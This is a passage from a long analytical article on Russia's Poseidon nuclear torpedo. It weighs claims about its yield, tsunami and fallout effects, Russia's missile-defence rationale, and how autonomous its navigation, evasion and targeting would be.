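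In October 2025, Putin said that Poseidon's power far exceeded that of Sarmat, Russia's newest heavy intercontinental missile, but his remark cannot establish that Poseidon's warhead is larger than two megatons. The Russian word *moshchnost* can mean either an engine's power or a bomb's yield. Army Recognition's *Russia claims successful launch of Poseidon nuclear submarine drone* translates it as "power", while IntelliNews' *Russia tests nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo, Putin says* has "power output". Putin had just been talking about the reactor, but if he meant engine power, the claim is false, because a large rocket's engines produce far more power than any reactor that would fit into Poseidon. If he meant yield, its truth depends on whether he was comparing Poseidon with one Sarmat warhead or all of them. Hruby expects Sarmat to carry 10 to 16 warheads with a combined yield of about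 eight megatons. A two-megaton Poseidon would be more powerful than any one of those warheads but much less powerful than all of them together.

Two megatons could destroy a port and much of the city around it. But a nuclear missile that exploded in the air above the same city would probably do more damage, according to Lemmer, because water absorbs part of an underwater explosion and nearby buildings shield those behind them. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only with roughly the cube root of its yield, so a 100-megaton blast would reach less than four times as far as a two-megaton one. Petersen points out that one submarine with 16 ballistic missiles, each carrying 6 to 10 warheads, is more destructive than many Poseidons.

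### The tsunami

In 2022 the Russian television host Dmitry Kiselyov claimed that Poseidon could raise a wave up to 500 metres high. IBTimes UK's *Retired Russian commander urges Vladimir Putin to use poseidon torpedoes* reports that a retired general, Yevgeny Buzhinsky, spoke of 1,000 feet, or about 300 metres, on another state television programme. In November 2020 Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, said that Russia was designing Poseidon to flood American coastal cities with "radioactive tsunamis". In October 2026 Boltenkov told Izvestia that Poseidon's explosion would send a tsunami over an opponent's coast.

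A simple calculation shows that a two-megaton warhead could not raise the 500-metre wave. Lifting a wedge of seawater 500 metres high at the crest, two kilometres from front to back and only ten kilometres wide would take about 8 × 10¹⁵ joules. That is all the energy in a two-megaton explosion, but most of that energy would go into heat, steam and shock waves. A 100-megaton explosion would release fifty times as much energy, so energy alone does not rule out a huge wave close to the explosion. The stronger objection concerns what happens to the wave as it travels.

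A great undersea earthquake lifts or drops the seabed along a fault hundreds of kilometres long, moving all the water above it. The resulting wave has a long, nearly straight front, and much of its energy travels in one direction, at right angles to the fault. Its wavelength is also far greater than the ocean's depth, which helps it cross an ocean with little loss. Waves from an explosion travel outwards from a point in a growing circle, so their energy is stretched over an ever longer front. They are also much shorter and vary in length, so they move at different speeds and spread apart. In deep water, their height is roughly inversely proportional to their distance from the explosion.

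The United States measured how waves from an underwater nuclear explosion shrink with distance in the 1946 Baker test, a blast of about 23 kilotons at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The highest waves were about 29 metres high at 300 metres from the explosion, 14 metres high at 600 metres, and less than 3 metres high at just under 4 kilometres. A two-megaton explosion would make larger waves, which could flood a harbour and its waterfront, but they would shrink with distance in much the same way.

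Militaries have repeatedly studied whether explosions could create tsunamis. In 1944 and 1945 New Zealand and the United States set off about 3,700 small test explosions in Project Seal. The researchers found that a single explosion would not produce a tsunami, but thought that a long line of charges a few kilometres offshore might, because it would imitate the shape of a fault. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told the Washington Post that the Soviet Union also studied such waves several times and always concluded that they would not work. In one of the studies, the idea was described as "absurd". According to Nicole Grajewski of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, Soviet institutes modelled explosions in Lake Ladoga and later at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, and found that the shallow continental shelf absorbed most of the waves' energy. American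 researchers reached a similar conclusion in a 1968 study for the Office of Naval Research.

A popular rebuttal of the tsunami claim reaches the right conclusion but relies on a misleading comparison. It puts the energy released by the 2011 earthquake off Japan at 163,000 times that of the Tsar Bomba, which works out to nearly 4 × 10²² joules. That figure matches the earthquake's seismic moment, which is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the area of the fault and the distance it slipped. Seismic moment has the same basic units as energy, but it measures the size of the rupture, not the energy that went into shaking or waves. The earthquake radiated an estimated 2 to 4 × 10¹⁷ joules as seismic waves, which is roughly the scale of the Tsar Bomba.

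Oceanographers used pressure gauges on the Pacific floor to estimate that the Japanese tsunami carried about 3 × 10¹⁵ joules, equivalent to less than one megaton. A two-megaton Poseidon would release more energy than that, but it could not reproduce the tsunami. An explosion turns only a small part of its energy into waves, and those waves are too short and spread out too quickly.

### Contamination

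Radioactive contamination is a more realistic danger than a giant wave, and the 2015 slide listed it as one of the weapon's purposes. When a nuclear weapon explodes in shallow water, it throws up a column of radioactive spray. As the column falls back, a dense mist called a base surge rolls outwards over the surface. In *More on Status-6/Kanyon* (Arms Control Wonk, 2015), the nuclear specialist Jeffrey Lewis cites an American government handbook that describes this effect in the Baker test. The radioactive cloud did not rise as high as it would have after a surface explosion, so much of the material rained out within a few thousand yards. It stuck to the target ships and was difficult to remove. Any crews aboard would have received considerable doses of radiation.

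The Baker test is only a partial guide to Poseidon's effects, because a two-megaton explosion would be nearly ninety times as powerful and most harbours are shallower than Bikini's lagoon. More of the debris would probably rise high into the air and drift with the wind, as it does after an explosion at ground level. The explosion could heavily contaminate the area around a city's port and also spread fallout further inland or out to sea, depending on the weather.

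Claims about how far the contamination would reach are much less certain. Euromaidan Press cites an estimate that a single Poseidon could make an area of 1,700 by 300 kilometres uninhabitable, about the size of Spain. The estimate comes from NukeMap, an online calculator that models explosions in the air and at ground level but not under water, and the article assumes a 100-megaton cobalt bomb. Russia has never confirmed that the warhead is designed to produce longer-lasting fallout. Without such a design, the most dangerous radiation would weaken quickly in the first days and weeks, although some contamination would remain for decades.

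## Why does Russia say it needs Poseidon, and do the reasons hold?

### The official case

From 1972 the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty kept the United States and the Soviet Union almost undefended against each other's missiles. Under its final terms, each side could have up to 100 interceptors in a single area. The Soviet Union protected Moscow, and the United States protected a missile base at Grand Forks, North Dakota. With so few interceptors, neither could hope to attack first and block the retaliation. In December 2001 the United States announced it would leave the treaty, saying it needed defences against smaller hostile states, and it left the following June.

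Putin blamed this decision for Russia's new weapons in his speech to parliament on 1 March 2018. Coalson and Schreck (2018) annotated the official transcript in *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech* for the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Putin listed interceptors in Alaska and California, new sites in Romania and Poland, and 35 American warships equipped for missile defence. He argued that New START was reducing the number of Russian missiles while the United States could add interceptors without limit, which would eventually lead to the "complete devaluation" of Russia's nuclear forces. He said Russia had therefore developed weapons that do not follow a ballistic path, including Poseidon. Poseidon travels deep under water, where interceptors designed to hit warheads in space cannot reach it.

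Russia's argument also concerns conventional weapons. In *Russia's Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the Brink of Collapse*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Starchak (2026) traces this part of the argument to the 1980s, when Soviet and Western experts noticed that accurate conventional missiles could replace nuclear ones for some tasks. Russia fell behind in such weapons after 1991. New START did not limit them, and later talks on missile defence collapsed. Russian officials came to fear that the United States could destroy much of Russia's nuclear force with long-range cruise missiles, then intercept whatever Russia fired back. Russia's 2014 military doctrine listed American missile defence and precision weapons as dangers.

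This argument does not require anyone in Washington to be planning an attack. Submarines take a decade to build and serve for several decades, so Russian planners have to consider what the United States might be able to do in 2040. If American leaders came to believe during a crisis that a first strike could succeed, Russia would be in danger whatever their earlier intentions.

Russian officials have recently said less about missile defence. When Putin gave awards to the developers of Poseidon and Burevestnik in November 2025, he credited them with ensuring "strategic parity for decades to come", according to TASS's *Burevestnik, Poseidon creation has historical significance for entire XXI century — Putin*. He also said that Russia was "not threatening anyone" and was developing its arsenal as other nuclear powers do, according to Interfax's *Russia not threatening anyone, developing its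 nuclear potential* (2025). In July 2026 Российская газета described Poseidon as a weapon of strategic deterrence, but the remarks it reported from Putin were only about when the weapon would be ready.

### Forty-four interceptors

Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, wrote for Brookings in 2015 that by 2018 the United States would have 44 interceptors fast enough to engage a long-range missile's warhead, and Russia would have some 1,500 warheads deployed on such missiles. That is about 34 warheads for each interceptor. Pifer concluded that the Russian military hardly needed a new weapon to get through American missile defenses and must have known it.

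The numbers changed little over the following decade. The United States reached 44 interceptors in 2017 and still had 44 in 2025, with plans for 20 more from 2028. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, put Russia's deployed missile warheads at about 1,500 in 2025. Putin's concern about warships gained some support in November 2020, when an American destroyer shot down a test target with the range of an intercontinental missile, using a type of interceptor that Pifer had not counted. However, the test simulated a simple attack on Hawaii, not a Russian salvo with decoys.

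Putin's own statements also weaken his case. When the United States announced its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2001, he called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In the 2018 speech he said Russia had already fitted all its intercontinental missile systems with effective and "modestly priced" means of overcoming missile defence. He also said that even the most advanced defences would be no obstacle to Sarmat, the new heavy missile. If both claims were true, Russia could retaliate without Poseidon.

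The timing also does not fully fit Russia's missile-defence rationale. In March 2013 the United States cancelled the fastest interceptor it had planned for Europe, which Russian officials had objected to most because it might have stopped their long-range missiles. Russia began building *Khabarovsk* sixteen months later. However, the United States announced 14 more interceptors for Alaska on the same day as the cancellation, so suspicious Russian planners could have concluded that the threat had only moved.

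### A force already reduced by a first strike

Russia's reply to Pifer is that 1,500 is the wrong number, because it would be retaliating with only what survived an American attack. In *What New Russian Nuclear Weapons Mean*, an article for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, Warren (2025) says Russia worries about future missile defences combined with future strikes on its nuclear forces. The more of those forces the strikes destroyed, the less the defences would have to stop.

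A simple calculation shows how the two would combine. Suppose Russia has 1,500 warheads on its missiles and the United States wants to strike first and then intercept every survivor:

| Russian warheads the defences can stop | Warheads the first strike must destroy | Share of the force |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (44 interceptors, four fired at each warhead) | 1,489 | 99% |
| 44 (every interceptor hits a different warhead) | 1,456 | 97% |
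| 300 (illustration of a larger defence) | 1,200 | 80% |
| 1,000 (illustration of a very large defence) | 500 | 33% |

With 44 interceptors, the United States would have to destroy nearly all of Russia's missiles before they could be launched, including those in hardened silos, on trucks that move around forests, and on submarines at sea. The calculation also ignores decoys, which would make interception harder. A surprise attack would catch many submarines in port and many trucks in their garages, which makes destroying most of the force more plausible. But even under the most favourable assumptions, the United States would need to destroy 97% of Russia's missile warheads. Russia's case is therefore weak for current defences and stronger for future ones that might stop hundreds of warheads.

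Western specialists have generally treated this worry as sincere but exaggerated. *Russia's Exotic Nuclear Weapons and Implications for the United States and NATO* (Kroenig, Massa and Trotti, 2020) reports on a workshop that the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, held with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The participants thought fear for Russia's deterrent was the most likely strategic motive for the new weapons. Kroenig and his co-authors call the Russian scenarios "fanciful", but add that even Russian experts who know the limits of current American systems fear what might replace them.

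Even if the fear is reasonable, Poseidon would address only part of it. It would avoid the interceptors but be as exposed to a first strike as the submarines that carry it. Russia has two such submarines, one still on trials, and plans for perhaps two more. An attacker could destroy any that were in port, along with their Poseidons. A seabed version such as Skif would reduce this problem, but nobody has shown that Russia has deployed one.

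Horowitz and colleagues add that a torpedo can reach only coastal targets. It could not attack missile fields, inland command centres or most US cities, so they judge that it would improve Russia's overall deterrent only marginally. But the threat of losing New York and a few other ports might be enough to deter an attack on Russia that otherwise seemed likely to succeed.

Russia could also have responded by building more ordinary missiles. Kroenig and his co-authors suggest that New START may have prevented this, since it limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers and did not explicitly cover a nuclear torpedo. But by the treaty's count in February 2018, a month before Putin's speech, Russia had only 527 deployed missiles and bombers, 173 below the limit. The treaty would have let Russia spread its warheads over many more mobile missiles, giving an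 attacker more targets to find, though cost may have prevented this. Since New START expired in February 2026, Russia has been legally free to put more warheads on its existing missiles, probably much faster and more cheaply than it can build submarines for Poseidon.

### What Golden Dome changes

For years, American officials answered Russian complaints by saying that US missile defences were meant for North Korea and Iran, and that the United States relied on the threat of retaliation to deter Russia. As late as 2020, Kroenig and his co-authors could write that Russian fears rested on a misunderstanding of this policy.

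President Donald Trump abandoned that answer in January 2025. He ordered a missile shield, soon renamed Golden Dome, to protect the United States from "peer" and "near-peer" adversaries as well as smaller ones. Peer adversaries can only mean countries such as Russia and China. The order called for interceptors in orbit and ways to defeat missiles before launch. To Russian officials, this would look much like the combination of strike and shield they had complained about. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion and promised to finish the system before his term ended in January 2029.

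A defence that could stop a full Russian attack is still a very long way off. Orbiting interceptors would try to hit a missile in the few minutes while its engines were burning. Because satellites keep moving, only a few would be close enough at any moment. Russia has more than 300 land-based missiles, and the American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that countering ten solid-fuel missiles launched in quick succession would take about 16,000 interceptors.

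Golden Dome therefore makes the Russian fear more reasonable, but it doesn't make it true. In 2018 Putin predicted that the United States would one day try to defend itself against Russia, and doing so is now stated American policy. But Golden Dome cannot be why Russia began work on Poseidon, because *Khabarovsk* had already been under construction for more than ten years when Trump signed the order.

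Trump's missile defense order covers attacks from the air, including by ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. That includes every nuclear delivery system Putin presented in 2018, such as Burevestnik, except Poseidon, which travels under water. This exception may help explain why Russia will keep Poseidon.

### Prestige, pressure and bargaining

After a day of discussion, the specialists at the Atlantic Council workshop were still puzzled about why Russia wanted the nuclear-powered weapons. Besides fear for its nuclear deterrent, they thought Russia's most important motive was a wish to show people at home and abroad that it was still a great power. The two motives are compatible, and officials, admirals and engineers may each have had their own reasons for supporting the project.

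Domestic politics shaped how Putin presented Poseidon. He gave the 2018 speech 17 days before a presidential election and spent about a third of it on weapons. Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* says he had little to offer that would improve ordinary Russians' lives and chose to exaggerate the American threat instead. Malcolm Chalmers of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, called the address "an election speech" in RUSI's *'Now you will listen'* (2018). He pointed out that Russia and the United States had been able to overwhelm each other's defences for decades.

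Russian media also use foreign alarm about Poseidon for a domestic audience. In July 2026 both Российская газета and the state broadcaster's news site reported that the Daily Express, a British tabloid, had called Poseidon frightening and described Putin's words about it as a warning. But such an expensive weapon can also embarrass the government at home. Kroenig and his co-authors note that Russian media had already criticised Poseidon, and they expected more criticism if the economy worsened.

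Other Russian officials use the weapon to threaten particular countries. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said in July 2026 that Moscow should keep living conditions in Britain as difficult as possible and that Poseidon was best suited to this, according to the news site Vesti. In a news report on the 2025 award ceremony, Edwards and Subkhanberdina wrote that analysts have interpreted such displays as efforts to discourage Western support for Ukraine. Medvedev has also made threats that go beyond Poseidon, writing in November 2026 that Russia sometimes had an "obligation" to use nuclear weapons, according to the Newsweek article *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026).

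Kroenig and his co-authors also imagine Russia applying more direct pressure by announcing during a crisis that a Poseidon is waiting near an American or allied harbour. They doubt Moscow would do it, because authoritarian governments, and Russia's in particular, prefer strict control from the top and would not want to lose a nuclear weapon or have an enemy destroy it. Verbal threats alone avoid that risk and require only that foreigners believe in the weapon.

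Starchak emphasises Poseidon's value as leverage. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, has said that Russia must answer Western threats by "creating new threats". According to Starchak, Russian leaders and pro-government experts argue that a very small number of Poseidons and Burevestniks would be enough to do this without drawing Russia into another arms race, but Starchak warns that the weapons could start one. Russia says that it has no duty to notify the United States of Poseidon tests, so every test could put American forces on alert. Many Russian experts also expect the United States not to build an equivalent, which would give Moscow something to trade in future negotiations. Putin gave some support to this account in 2018, when he said that Russia had spoken openly about its plans for new weapons since 2004 mainly to encourage talks. He complained that nobody had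 wanted to listen and told them to "listen now".

But Russia can only use Poseidon for bargaining if it is willing to give the weapon up in return for the right concessions, and Starchak doubts that it is. He compares Poseidon and Burevestnik with Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which Moscow has kept since the 1990s to make up for NATO's stronger conventional forces. On this view, Russian leaders want Poseidon partly because they expect American superiority in conventional missiles to last, whatever happens to missile defence.

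### A weapon for a regional war?

Putin said in 2018 that the new underwater vehicles could attack carrier groups, coastal fortifications and infrastructure with either conventional or nuclear warheads. Russia might therefore want Poseidon for a war in Europe or the Pacific short of an all-out nuclear exchange. *Russian Novel Nuclear Weapons and War-Fighting Capabilities* (Warren, 2025), an article in the US Army War College's journal, considers this possibility for all the new weapons. Russian strategists worry that they could not stop American carrier groups, so a weapon that could destroy a whole group would appeal to them.

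Warren still thinks Poseidon is most likely a second-strike weapon. Carriers move, so *Belgorod* might have to come close to a carrier group to attack it, and would then risk being hunted by American forces. The Tsirkon, a hypersonic anti-ship missile already in Russian service, is better suited to attacking carriers and can carry a conventional warhead. Horowitz and colleagues think that in a limited war Poseidon would be more useful against ships than against targets on land. Destroying a port with a very large warhead would probably provoke the full American response that Russia was trying to avoid, whereas a nuclear attack on ships would kill far fewer civilians.

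Poseidon's design also counts against a regional role. A weapon for attacking ports in Norway or carriers in the Norwegian Sea would not need a reactor or a range of 10,000 kilometres. Russia may have added these targets to make an intercontinental weapon sound more useful, or its navy may have found uses for a weapon it was going to receive anyway.

### Which explanation fits what Russia bought?

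Russia's purchases are better evidence of its motives than its speeches, because submarines are expensive and officials can tailor their words to an audience. Russia started building the submarine *Khabarovsk* in secret, which is evidence against both the idea that Poseidon is a hoax and the idea that its original purpose was publicity or threats. Publicity and pressure explain Moscow's statements about Poseidon much better than its decision to build the submarine.

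Bargaining explains Poseidon better, but not completely. Starchak notes that by 2018 Russia had stopped work on a rail-based missile and on the RS-26 Rubezh, a mobile ballistic missile. New START would have covered both, and he thinks cancelling them freed money for weapons outside the treaty. A government would do this if it wanted either leverage or extra forces beyond the treaty's limits. But work on *Khabarovsk* had already been under way for several years, so the cancellations can help explain only why the project continued. Russia also started a second submarine, *Orenburg*, in 2025, which it did not need for a bargaining chip.

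Industrial interests probably helped to keep the project going. Warren lists domestic actors' interests among the main drivers of Russia's nuclear modernisation, and the Atlantic Council workshop considered whether Putin might be using the new weapons to channel money to arms manufacturers. The Rubin design bureau in St Petersburg developed Poseidon and would gain from further orders, as would the shipyard. These interests could explain why Russia revived an idea that its navy had twice rejected and why it persisted through years of delay. But no one has published documents showing that Rubin lobbied for the weapon. The cancelled missiles also had designers and factories that stood to gain, so lobbying alone cannot explain why Poseidon survived.

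Russia's purchases fit best with the view that Poseidon is limited insurance against future American defences. Submarines take years to design, so a construction start in 2014 suggests that Russia made its decisions around 2010, when New START had left missile defence and precision weapons unrestricted and talks on missile defence were failing. The planned fleet is also small, and most of Russia's money for retaliation has gone into ordinary nuclear forces. Putin reported in 2018 that the armed forces had recently received 80 new intercontinental missiles, 102 submarine-launched missiles and three missile submarines. Russia has let the Poseidon programme run for more than a decade, whereas a government that expected to lose its deterrent soon would have treated it as urgent.

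This conclusion is only an inference from ships and dates. The record could look much the same if admirals had wanted a prestigious weapon and used American missile defence to justify it. Secret construction and a small fleet make the insurance explanation more likely, but they are not evidence of how frightened Russian leaders were.

### Does insecurity lead to riskier automation?

Poseidon is a common illustration of the claim by Horowitz and colleagues that states will accept more dangerous forms of autonomy if they fear they couldn't retaliate after a nuclear attack. Automating nuclear forces creates a risk of accidents, hacking and loss of control for any state, but it offers more benefit to a state whose retaliation would otherwise be likely to fail.

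They support the claim with two other cases. Former Soviet officers said Perimeter was meant to reassure Soviet leaders that retaliation would follow even if they were killed, so they would not have to launch on an uncertain warning. Chinese officials worry that they might not notice a disarming attack, and China has invested in AI to help its forces recognise one sooner. In both cases the state automated, or is trying to automate, the part of the process it feared would fail.

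Poseidon's lack of a crew does not show that Russia fits this pattern. Russian leaders say they fear for their second strike, and they are building an uncrewed nuclear weapon to protect it, but the theory is about accepting additional risk from automation. No navy puts people aboard a torpedo, and the Soviet T-15 of the early 1950s, designed before the United States had any missile defences, had no crew either. Poseidon needs to steer itself because it is a one-way weapon that travels a very long way under water, and even an entirely secure state that wanted such a weapon would have to build it the same way.

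Russia is also a poor test of the theory because Perimeter helped inspire it, so the theory will tend to fit Russia. The argument also risks being circular. If the main evidence that Russian leaders are afraid is that they built Poseidon, then Poseidon cannot also be evidence of what fear makes leaders do. Prestige or industrial lobbying could have produced the same vehicle without any fear. Horowitz and colleagues mention that a regime afraid of a coup might also automate its nuclear forces so that fewer officers are involved.

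The support for the theory would be much stronger if there were evidence that Russia had let Poseidon's software make a decision it would otherwise have left to people, because it feared they might be dead or out of contact. In the system Russia has built so far, a submarine crew would still release Poseidon. Starchak observes that this makes the vehicle less autonomous. It also means that much of Russia's insurance against a first strike depends on a crew surviving the strike.

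## Which decisions would Poseidon make for itself?

After a crew releases Poseidon, its machinery and software have to do everything up to the explosion without human input, except for any orders that might reach it on the way. But people can load a route, depth and target into its memory before launch, and the software then only carries out their choices. Poseidon would make its own decision only if it had to judge a situation that its designers and operators had not settled in advance.

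### Launch and reactor control

To start the reactor safely after the booster launch that Putin described in October 2025, the software has to confirm that the vehicle is clear, level it off and raise the reactor's power in the right order. An ordinary torpedo goes through much the same sequence, apart from the reactor steps. According to Hruby, Putin claimed in 2018 that the power unit was 100 times smaller than those in modern submarines and reached full power 200 times faster. If the reactor starts nearly that fast, even an engineer on board would probably have to leave the startup to automatic controls.

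Between 1970 and 1988 the Soviet Union put about thirty small reactors into orbit to power radar satellites, with nobody aboard to run them. One of the satellites, Kosmos 954, fell on northern Canada in 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Poseidon's reactor would be much more powerful, but rule-based controls are generally good at holding a reactor's temperature and power level.

Reactor faults are the difficult case. If a power station's reactor overheats, automatic systems shut it down. A Poseidon that did the same in mid-ocean would lose its propulsion and probably sink, so its designers might let a damaged reactor keep running, which a power station's designers never would. The designers, rather than the torpedo, would still be making that decision, years before the voyage, and nobody outside the programme knows what they chose.

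### Navigation without satellites

Satellite navigation does not work under water, because seawater absorbs the radio signals. Submarines and underwater drones rely instead on dead reckoning, which means tracking every movement from a known starting position. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes measure changes in direction. A computer adds up the accelerations to find the speed, then adds up the speeds to find the distance travelled. An enemy cannot jam this process, since it needs no outside signal. But every measurement is slightly wrong, and the errors accumulate as the vehicle travels.

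Small navigation errors add up over a long voyage. One degree of latitude is 60 nautical miles, so if the gyroscopes' estimate of the vertical drifts by a hundredth of a degree every hour, the error in the estimated position grows by about 0.6 nautical miles an hour, even if everything else works perfectly.

Doppler sonar can slow this drift. It bounces sound off the seabed and uses the change in pitch to calculate the vehicle's speed over the ground. But typical sets have to be within a few hundred metres of the bottom, and in much of the North Atlantic a vehicle at a depth of 1,000 metres would be two or three kilometres above it. The sonar could instead measure speed relative to the surrounding water, but it would then miss any current. A current of half a knot would put the position estimate off by about 28 nautical miles after 57 hours, the time a fast crossing from the Barents Sea to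 New York would take.

A seabed map can correct the position as well as the speed. The vehicle measures its depth with a pressure gauge and its height above the bottom with an echo sounder, then compares the resulting seabed profile with a stored map. This works well over canyons and ridges but badly over flat plains, where one stretch looks like another. The approach to New York suits the method because the Hudson Canyon cuts into the edge of the continental shelf south-east of the harbour. *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (Furgolle, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, lists this method, called terrain-aided navigation, as a field of current research, although some underwater drones already use it.

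The software then has to combine measurements of very different quality. The usual tool is the Kalman filter, a mathematical method from 1960 that gives more weight to measurements with smaller expected errors. A 2024 paper by Amosov and Amosova of the Russian Academy of Sciences, *Особенности алгоритмов навигации для разных типов беспилотных аппаратов*, lists both the Kalman filter and neural networks as subjects. It deals with navigation for unmanned vehicles in the air, on land and under water. So Russian engineers are studying machine learning for navigation, but Poseidon could navigate without it.

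A satellite fix would remove the accumulated error at once, but to get one Poseidon would have to slow down and bring an antenna to the surface, where ships and aircraft might notice it. The satellites might also be gone if Russia used Poseidon after a nuclear exchange. Covert Shores' *Killing KANYON* suggests that Russia may have wanted the weapon partly because it could navigate without satellites. GLONASS, Russia's satellite navigation system, could at most supply occasional corrections, though some online descriptions list it as Poseidon's guidance.

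### How far off course would it be?

Russia has not published a drift rate for Poseidon, but other inertial systems give a sense of the range. American aviation rules for long flights allow a drift of up to two nautical miles an hour on 95% of flights. Manufacturers of systems for submarines advertise about one nautical mile a day, or better. If errors grow steadily and nothing corrects them, Poseidon would miss its aim point by these distances:

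| Drift rate | Fast crossing (57 hours at 70 knots) | Slow crossing (200 hours at 20 knots) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nautical miles an hour (airliner limit) | 114 nautical miles (211 km) | 400 nautical miles (741 km) |
| 1 nautical mile a day (submarine grade) | 2.4 nautical miles (4.4 km) | 8.3 nautical miles (15 km) |

An airliner's system would therefore be useless for an uncorrected crossing, while a submarine's would bring Poseidon to within about 4.4 kilometres of its target. A large warhead can make up for much of that error. A one-megaton explosion at ground level would destroy ordinary houses out to a little over four kilometres, and two megatons would do the same out to about 5.5 kilometres, by the cube-root rule. The blast from an underwater explosion would not reach as far, but a big port has several kilometres of waterfront, and the contamination named as an aim on the 2015 slide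 would cover a wider area than the blast. In October 2026, the Russian newspaper Izvestia described Poseidon's targets as "area targets" on an enemy's coast, meaning targets spread out enough that a weapon need not hit an exact point.

A conventional warhead, which Putin has mentioned as an option, would do no damage to its target if it missed by four kilometres. Hruby writes that the less accurate Russia's new weapons are, the more likely they are to need a nuclear warhead.

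Poseidon would need more accurate navigation to avoid the coast than to destroy its target, though. The mouth of Lower New York Bay, the destination Horowitz and colleagues used for their travel times, is about nine kilometres wide, so an error of 4.4 kilometres could put Poseidon on a beach beside it. The mouth is also some 20 kilometres from Manhattan, too far for a two-megaton warhead to destroy the city centre. To get closer, Poseidon would have to pass through the Narrows, a strait less than two kilometres wide, which would require a fresh position fix. Russian planners could avoid this problem by settling for the outer harbour, where modest navigation would be enough, but the weapon would then be less destructive than most descriptions of Poseidon imply.

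### Obstacles

At 70 knots Poseidon would travel 36 metres every second. If a forward-looking sonar detected an underwater cliff 500 metres ahead, the software would have about 14 seconds to turn a vehicle 24 metres long. Planners could more easily route it well clear of charted mountains and keep it high above the bottom. Charts are incomplete, so it could still hit an uncharted mountain, but so could a vessel with a crew. In January 2005 the American submarine *San Francisco* ran into an underwater mountain that was missing from its crew's chart, and one sailor died.

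Underwater drones can already steer around obstacles and adjust their routes. Furgolle still calls them "largely pre-programmed", because they react within limits that engineers have set. A deep ocean crossing requires no more than that. The last few kilometres would be much harder because of shallow water, wrecks and passing ships, which gives planners another reason to settle for an explosion outside the harbour.

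### Would it evade pursuers?

The boldest claim about Poseidon's software comes from Vladimir Tuchkov's December 2016 article for the Russian news site Svobodnaya Pressa. Horowitz and colleagues cite the article for the suggestion that Poseidon might use AI to get past anti-submarine forces. It appeared 15 months before Putin presented the weapon, when little was public except the television slide and reports of a launch from *Sarov*. Tuchkov may have had a source inside the programme, but the date makes it more likely that he was guessing.

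Poseidon could also evade pursuers without AI. Engineers could program it to change course at irregular intervals, or to dive and speed up whenever it detects a sonar pulse. In both cases, people would have chosen the behaviour in advance. The software would be making the decision itself if it recognised a type of warship by its sound, worked out what the ship was likely to do and chose a manoeuvre to defeat it. Torpedoes already do some of this. Furgolle cites France's F21 Artemis as one that is getting better at tactical decisions. But a torpedo makes these decisions during a short attack, against a target that the crew that fired it has usually identified.

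Poseidon's speed would make this kind of evasion difficult. At speed, its own noise would drown out faint sounds, so it would have to slow down to listen properly. An enemy could also exploit its reactions by broadcasting false sonar signals to drive it into shallow water or towards an ambush. These are good reasons to accept Sutton's view that Poseidon's route will be simple and fairly direct.

A direct route is predictable. Sutton suggests in Covert Shores that aircraft could lay sensors and torpedo-armed mines across Poseidon's path, since existing torpedoes would struggle to catch it from behind. But Russian planners could make such ambushes harder, without any onboard intelligence, by giving every Poseidon a different route before launch.

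Russian descriptions of the weapon emphasize its speed and depth more than its software. Boltenkov told Izvestia that only certain torpedoes could catch Poseidon, and then only in theory and with a lot of luck, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix. If he is right, Poseidon would have little need for software to evade defenders.

Official language is even vaguer. *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems* (Barton and Plunkett, 2025), a report for the defence publisher Janes, says that when Russia launched *Khabarovsk* in November 2025, the defence ministry said the submarine would use modern underwater weapons, "including robotic systems of various types". "Robotic" could describe anything from a simple autopilot to a machine that chooses its own targets, so the phrase is not evidence of AI guidance.

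The Russian state paid for research in this field while Poseidon was under development. A project that ran from October 2014 to the end of 2016 aimed to build a control system "with elements of artificial intelligence" for a new generation of autonomous underwater transport vehicles. Its planned budget was 13.3 million roubles, or roughly $320,000 at the time, according to a project summary on the website of the Institute of Automation and Control Processes in Vladivostok. The project is very weak evidence about Poseidon, because its title refers to transport vehicles and its budget would pay for a small research team but not for the guidance system of a nuclear weapon.

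### Choosing a target

In July 2026 Российская газета described an attack on an enemy's coast as Poseidon's main task. Ports don't move, so planners can store a port's coordinates before launch. Poseidon then only has to reach them, and would not have to recognise New York or choose it over Boston.

An aircraft carrier is a much harder target. Lemmer reports that in July 2018 the defence ministry repeated Putin's claim that Poseidon could attack carrier groups. Covert Shores' *Russian ‘Poseidon’ Intercontinental, nuclear armed, undersea autonomous torpedo demystified* (2018) describes a ministry video from the same year that showed attacks on a carrier and a port, and calls the carrier attack an idea of "debatable merit".

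The problem is that a carrier can travel far before Poseidon arrives. Suppose a submarine releases Poseidon 1,000 nautical miles from a carrier that can sail at 30 knots. Poseidon would take just over 14 hours to get there at 70 knots, and by then the carrier could be anywhere within about 430 nautical miles of its starting point, an area of nearly two million square kilometres. Even a two-megaton warhead would seriously damage ships in only a tiny part of that area. If the submarine came within 100 nautical miles, the area would shrink to about 20,000 square kilometres, but the submarine would be in much greater danger.

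Lemmer sees two solutions to this problem. Russian command could send updates on the carrier's position, or Poseidon could track the ships by listening for them. He thinks both would be hard to do without revealing the vehicle. Some reports, which Hruby mentions without endorsing, say Poseidon has a sonar in its nose for attacking carriers. Sonar would be useful near the end of the voyage, but it could not search two million square kilometres.

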